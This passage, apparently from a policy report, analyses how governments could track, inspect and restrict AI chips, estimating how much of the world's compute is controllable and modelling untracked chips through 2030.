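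Inspections are more reliable, though a determined owner can fool inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with dummy servers labelled with the serial numbers of machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work and to look for tampered labels. Video inspections cost less but are easier to stage, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video.

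They also propose inspecting chips at random. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to an American embassy or similar office, which would check and return them. If an owner had secretly moved a tenth of its chips to China, 30 random requests would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it. If it had moved only one chip in a hundred, the chance would be 26 per cent. The owner would lose little working time, since data centres already swap out faulty chips.

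Electricity use can help locate large sites. The chips alone in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of that size from their substations, transmission lines and waste heat. They also suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is much easier to overlook because it draws only 0.7 megawatts. Inspectors also can't tell AI training from climate modelling by power use, and Ansari found no published figures on how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

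BIS is short of staff for all of this. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think that would be enough. They recommend using private auditors accredited by BIS, but no such system exists yet.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would bring most existing chips under inspection. Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. About 38 RTX 5090s in one network would also reach the limit.

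The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. At 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed under the cluster limit could therefore train small models unobserved but would struggle to train a banned one.

Private owners would keep legal title to their chips and could keep using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centres could stay where they were, with inspectors and monitoring equipment. Most clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its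 destruction, which would stop repair shops from secretly repairing it.

The largest clusters would come first:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 |

The draft treaty itself is stricter, allowing only 120 days for everything. The slower timetable looks more realistic, and even that is very ambitious.

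The cluster limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a task that had required 16 H100s would need less than one. The plan therefore also includes a ban on some AI research, which many people who accept data centre inspections would reject.

### Are old chips too scattered to find?

Monitoring chip production is easier than finding chips already sold. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023, and inspectors could record each chip as it left. Chips already sold may have changed hands several times, and some owners have a strong reason to hide them. Scher and colleagues expect the US and Chinese governments each to assume the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations wouldn't reassure either.

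They reply that most computing power is in relatively few large sites, so a search that starts with the largest would find most of it quickly. Ownership patterns support this, since five companies that depend on US law own most of the world's stock of computing power. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

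That reply works better for counting computing power than for enforcing their treaty. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 operations in 12 days, and 100 could do it in 117 days. So a search could find nearly all the world's computing power and still miss clusters big enough to break the rule.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre can still run a forbidden training job, so inspectors would also have to check what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. They are meant to verify compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months, while protecting the owners' models and data from theft. Each layer, if complete, could in principle detect violations by itself, and the others would make up for its mistakes.

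| Layer | How it works | Use with existing chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing | Relies on chip suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Possible for some versions | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
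| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Possible | Unsolved technical problems, and both sides have to trust the cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready now | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready now | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | States spy on each other | Already in use | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

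Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips could eventually give the most precise results. Taps and sensors look more promising for existing chips, because inspectors could add them to a data centre without replacing its hardware. But a state could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. The human layers could start at once, but nobody knows how much assurance they would give against a small, loyal team.

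Ansari's 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms reaches a similar result. Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use are ready now. Software-based location checks and chip registries need some engineering but no new science. Reliable meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches need research. A scheme in which several governments must approve each training run is still speculative.

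Some monitoring methods that are ready to use depend on users being honest. In tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signs. But accuracy falls when a developer splits the training across several cloud companies, and researchers haven't systematically tested the software on training that a developer has disguised.

How much assurance a government needs depends on whom it suspects. Ordinary companies have a lot to lose, so billing records and occasional inspections may be enough to deter them. A state can extract keys, bribe inspectors and build its own equipment. Ansari argues that even against a state, the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to the same standard, but they also have inventories of the material they check. Inspectors of AI chips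 would first need to get an inventory from a registry or a search.

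## How fast is the controllable share of computing power shrinking?

Most measures of the controllable share have held steady or risen since 2024. The controllable share is the part of the world's AI compute that a specified authority could locate and restrict by a specified means, so its size depends on the authority. The US government can order an American company to switch off chips in Ohio, but it has far less power over a foreign company's chips in Johor, Malaysia. The Chinese government can restrict the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers, but the US government can't.

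| Share of the world's AI compute | Who could restrict it, and how | Rough size | Direction since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by US companies | The US government, through orders to the owners | Over 71% | Rising |
| On chips subject to US export law | BIS, through licences and penalties | About 95% on paper, 92% without smuggled chips | Probably little change |
| In sites large enough to find | Any government with good intelligence, through inspections or pressure | At least a quarter | Unknown |
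| Within reach of a US–China agreement | Both governments, each on its own territory | About 82% | Probably rising |

### Where each share is heading

The five hyperscalers alone increased their share of the world's compute from 63 to 71 per cent in under two years. There is no published figure for all American companies, but Dean's April 2025 forecast implies that their share will rise from 82 per cent at the end of 2024 to 87 per cent at the end of 2027. The forecast has the combined share of Chinese and other foreign owners falling from 18 to 13 per cent over the same period.

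The hyperscalers' part of that could now fall without weakening Washington's control. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom planned to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. Those chips would no longer count as Google's, but an American company would still own them. A growing proportion of new chips is also going to the United States. According to Epoch AI's import data, reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the country received 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026.

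Nobody has published the share of compute that is subject to US export law, but it is easy to approximate. Epoch AI tracks five chip designers, and only Huawei isn't American. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had sold chips equal to 904,000 H100s by the end of 2025, over three-quarters of them Huawei's. That is about 4.5 per cent of the world total, which leaves roughly 95 per cent under US law. (BIS also claims authority over some of Huawei's chips, but it can't enforce that claim inside China.)

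A legal claim on a smuggled chip is also of little use, and without those chips the controllable share drops to about 92 per cent. Rented chips were a bigger gap until November 2026. One published estimate of how much compute Chinese companies use abroad, a simulation by ChinaTalk, has a median of about 1 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It combines guesses about known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, with a multiplier for undiscovered ones. On that estimate, Chinese companies had access to a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of the world's compute. The November rule brought large rentals under BIS licensing without moving any chips, so the controllable share can change as soon as the law does.

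For sites large enough to find, the best available figure is a minimum. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026. They came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. (Those two numbers imply a total of 44 million, which is high for July, perhaps because some of the sites were still under construction.)

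An intelligence agency could presumably find many more sites than a research group can. Even from outside, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Barnett thinks relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's computing power. But no one has published an estimate of the share in sites above 1,000 or 10,000 H100s, so there is no way to tell whether that share is growing.

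GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) says people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the US and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. In Epoch AI's import data, the two countries together received 82 per cent of the compute added since 2022. If China's share stayed near 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, they received about 88 per cent of that period's additions. An agreement between them might cover a smaller share, because Barnett expects that some states won't open their military data centres to inspectors, or a larger share if each government brought in its allies.

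The scenario website Europe 2031 has published a forecast by region, which draws heavily on Dean's. It gives the United States a little under 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, China about 15, Europe about 5 and everyone else about 11. The combined US and Chinese share would therefore hardly change. (The forecast measures compute in gigawatts of electricity, which favours China's less efficient chips. China's current share is about 11 per cent in gigawatts but only 5 per cent in H100-equivalents.)

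Compute outside the two countries would still grow greatly. Of a forecast 370 gigawatts, Europe and the rest of the world would have about 59, twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026. Developers have already announced very large projects totaling almost 24 gigawatts in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

### China's own chips

Huawei will make nearly as much computing power in 2026 as all Chinese designers had sold in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* had reported a lower 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies,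 enough for about 800,000 of Huawei's main chips, which contain two dies each.

Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a cheaper and slower kind of memory, and around 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, when Nvidia's could be close to 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it could make 11 million.

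Factory capacity is a looser limit. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought 20,000 would be ample for Huawei's needs. The Decoder reports that Huawei's own factories could soon rival SMIC's. However, SMIC's yields are low and its production is slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. Huawei has made the dies in its newest chips about 40 per cent smaller, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

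Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production.

This new supply may matter more than leakage from the old stock. If smugglers each year diverted 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would take 200,000 in the first year and fewer in later years as the chips wore out. A factory makes new chips every year, and there is no foreign seller for BIS to penalise. In that optimistic scenario, Huawei's 2030 output would be 18 to 27 times the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

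These chips are beyond BIS's control, but an agreement that included Beijing could cover them from the day they left the factory. Over the next few years, chips exported under US licenses could add more computing power to China's stock than Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

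### A small share can still be a large quantity

The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling were about 3 per cent of the world's compute. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations:

*660,000 chips × 990 trillion operations a second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^27*

That is more than four times what Grok 4's training took. The calculation assumes that all the chips are joined in one cluster, but they belong to many different owners. A company with 2,400 H100s, the size of one known order, would need over three years to reach 10^26 operations. For now, being split among owners limits what the smuggled chips can do much more than their small share of the total does. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, by the end of 2030 the same company could take about 15 days to match a model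 trained with 10^26 operations in 2026.

The controllable share is still the right measure for keeping a lead, because frontier training runs grow along with the stock of computing power. GPT-4 took only about 25,000 GPUs in 2023, according to CSIS.

### A scenario for 2030

A simple calculation shows how the assumptions interact. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and the authorities have lost track of 3 per cent of them, the proportion that smugglers had taken a year earlier. Then

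*untracked chips in 2030 = survivors of today's untracked chips + leakage rate × survivors of the new chips*

The central case makes four assumptions:

- The world's stock doubles every year. The Europe 2031 forecast implies growth of about 1.65-fold a year in electricity, and Dean's figures imply that each watt will do about 1.2 times as much computing every year. The alternatives are 1.3-fold, for a sharp slowdown, and 2.5-fold, which is how fast Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that sales had grown since 2024.
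- Three per cent of new chips leak, with alternatives of 1 and 10 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025 was 3.6 per cent of the computing power sold. Trade records give some independent support for smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.
- Chips last five years on average, so a fifth of them retire each year. The alternatives are three and ten years.
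- Methods improve threefold a year, with alternatives of twofold and tenfold.

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes owners could sort all the untracked chips into clusters of exactly the right size.

| | Untracked share | Untracked chips (H100e) | H100s needed to match a 10^26 model of 2026 in 100 days | Such training runs possible at once |
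|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 3% | 1.5 million | 29,000 | 52 |
| **End of 2030:** central case | 3% | 24 million | 360 | 67,000 |
| Leakage of 1% | 1.1% | 8.4 million | 360 | 23,000 |
| Leakage of 10% | 9.8% | 79 million | 360 | 220,000 |
| No leakage after 2026 | 0.08% | 0.6 million | 360 | 1,700 |
| Stock grows 1.3-fold a year | 3% | 4.3 million | 360 | 12,000 |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 3% | 59 million | 360 | 160,000 |
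| Chips last 3 or 10 years | 3% | 24 million | 360 | 67,000 |
| Methods improve 2-fold a year | 3% | 24 million | 1,800 | 13,000 |
| Methods improve 10-fold a year | 3% | 24 million | 3 | 8 million |

Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the number of possible training runs. The tenfold case allows over 600 times as many runs as the twofold case, though the tenfold rate may not hold for runs on as few as three chips. Varying the growth of the stock changes the number about 14-fold, and varying leakage from 1 to 10 per cent changes it about ninefold.

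For the untracked share, only leakage matters much. It ends up close to the leakage rate however fast the stock grows.

Chip lifespan makes no difference in the central case, because untracked chips wear out as fast as tracked ones and new chips leak at the current rate. At leakage rates of 1 or 10 per cent, lifespan changes the result by at most 3 per cent. It matters more if leakage stops, because 1 million untracked H100-equivalents would remain in 2030 if chips lasted ten years instead of five.

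### Is the window for restraint closing?

Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to do so. Barnett has in mind the kind of treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and lists 15 developments that would make such a system harder to run. They include untracked chips, better methods for training across scattered sites, the release of a dangerous model, and an economy so dependent on AI that limits would be unacceptable.

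Barnett classifies only four of the 15 developments as reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips between these groups, as "difficult" to reverse. Hidden facilities full of chips could in principle be found and emptied, but chips spread among many owners might never be recovered. The developments also make each other worse. For instance, better training methods are more dangerous when there is more untracked hardware to use them on.

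Barnett points out that nobody knows how much untracked hardware would be too much, and that there is no reliable way to predict a model's capabilities before its developer trains it. Governments might discover the limit only after passing it, so Barnett wants them to act early.

The argument against alarm is that the stock of computing power is growing fast and is concentrated, which Barnett concedes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US has room to slow its AI development because it has about nine times as much compute as China. Even if a tenth of the two countries' combined compute moved from the US to China, the ratio would still be 4 to 1. Parrack lists failing export controls among the objections to this argument. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) adds that production can't keep up with demand, which gives the US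 more leverage over who gets chips.

The table supports the optimists' view of shares. If leakage stopped at the end of 2026, the untracked share would fall from 3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent by 2030. That depends on rapid growth in the stock of computing power. If the stock grew only 1.3-fold a year, the untracked share would still be about 0.4 per cent in 2030. Epoch AI warns that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

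The table supports Barnett on quantities. Even with no further leakage, the untracked chips could handle 1,700 training runs at once in 2030, compared with 52 at the end of 2026. Each year, a fifth of those chips wear out, but better methods make the rest three times as useful for reaching a fixed level of capability.

The scenario also shows why there is no visible point of no return. In the central case, by about May 2027 the untracked chips together could perform a 100-day training run equivalent to 10^28 operations with 2026 methods. That figure rises to 10^29 by August 2028 and 10^30 by the end of 2029. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model needs, so it's unclear which of these dates matters, if any. That uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence that the point of no return is close.

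Barnett recommends measures that would cost relatively little now. Governments could search for stockpiles, require new chips to have location checks that owners can't turn off, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. In the scenario, cutting leakage from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the number of possible training runs as much as delaying algorithmic progress by about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold.
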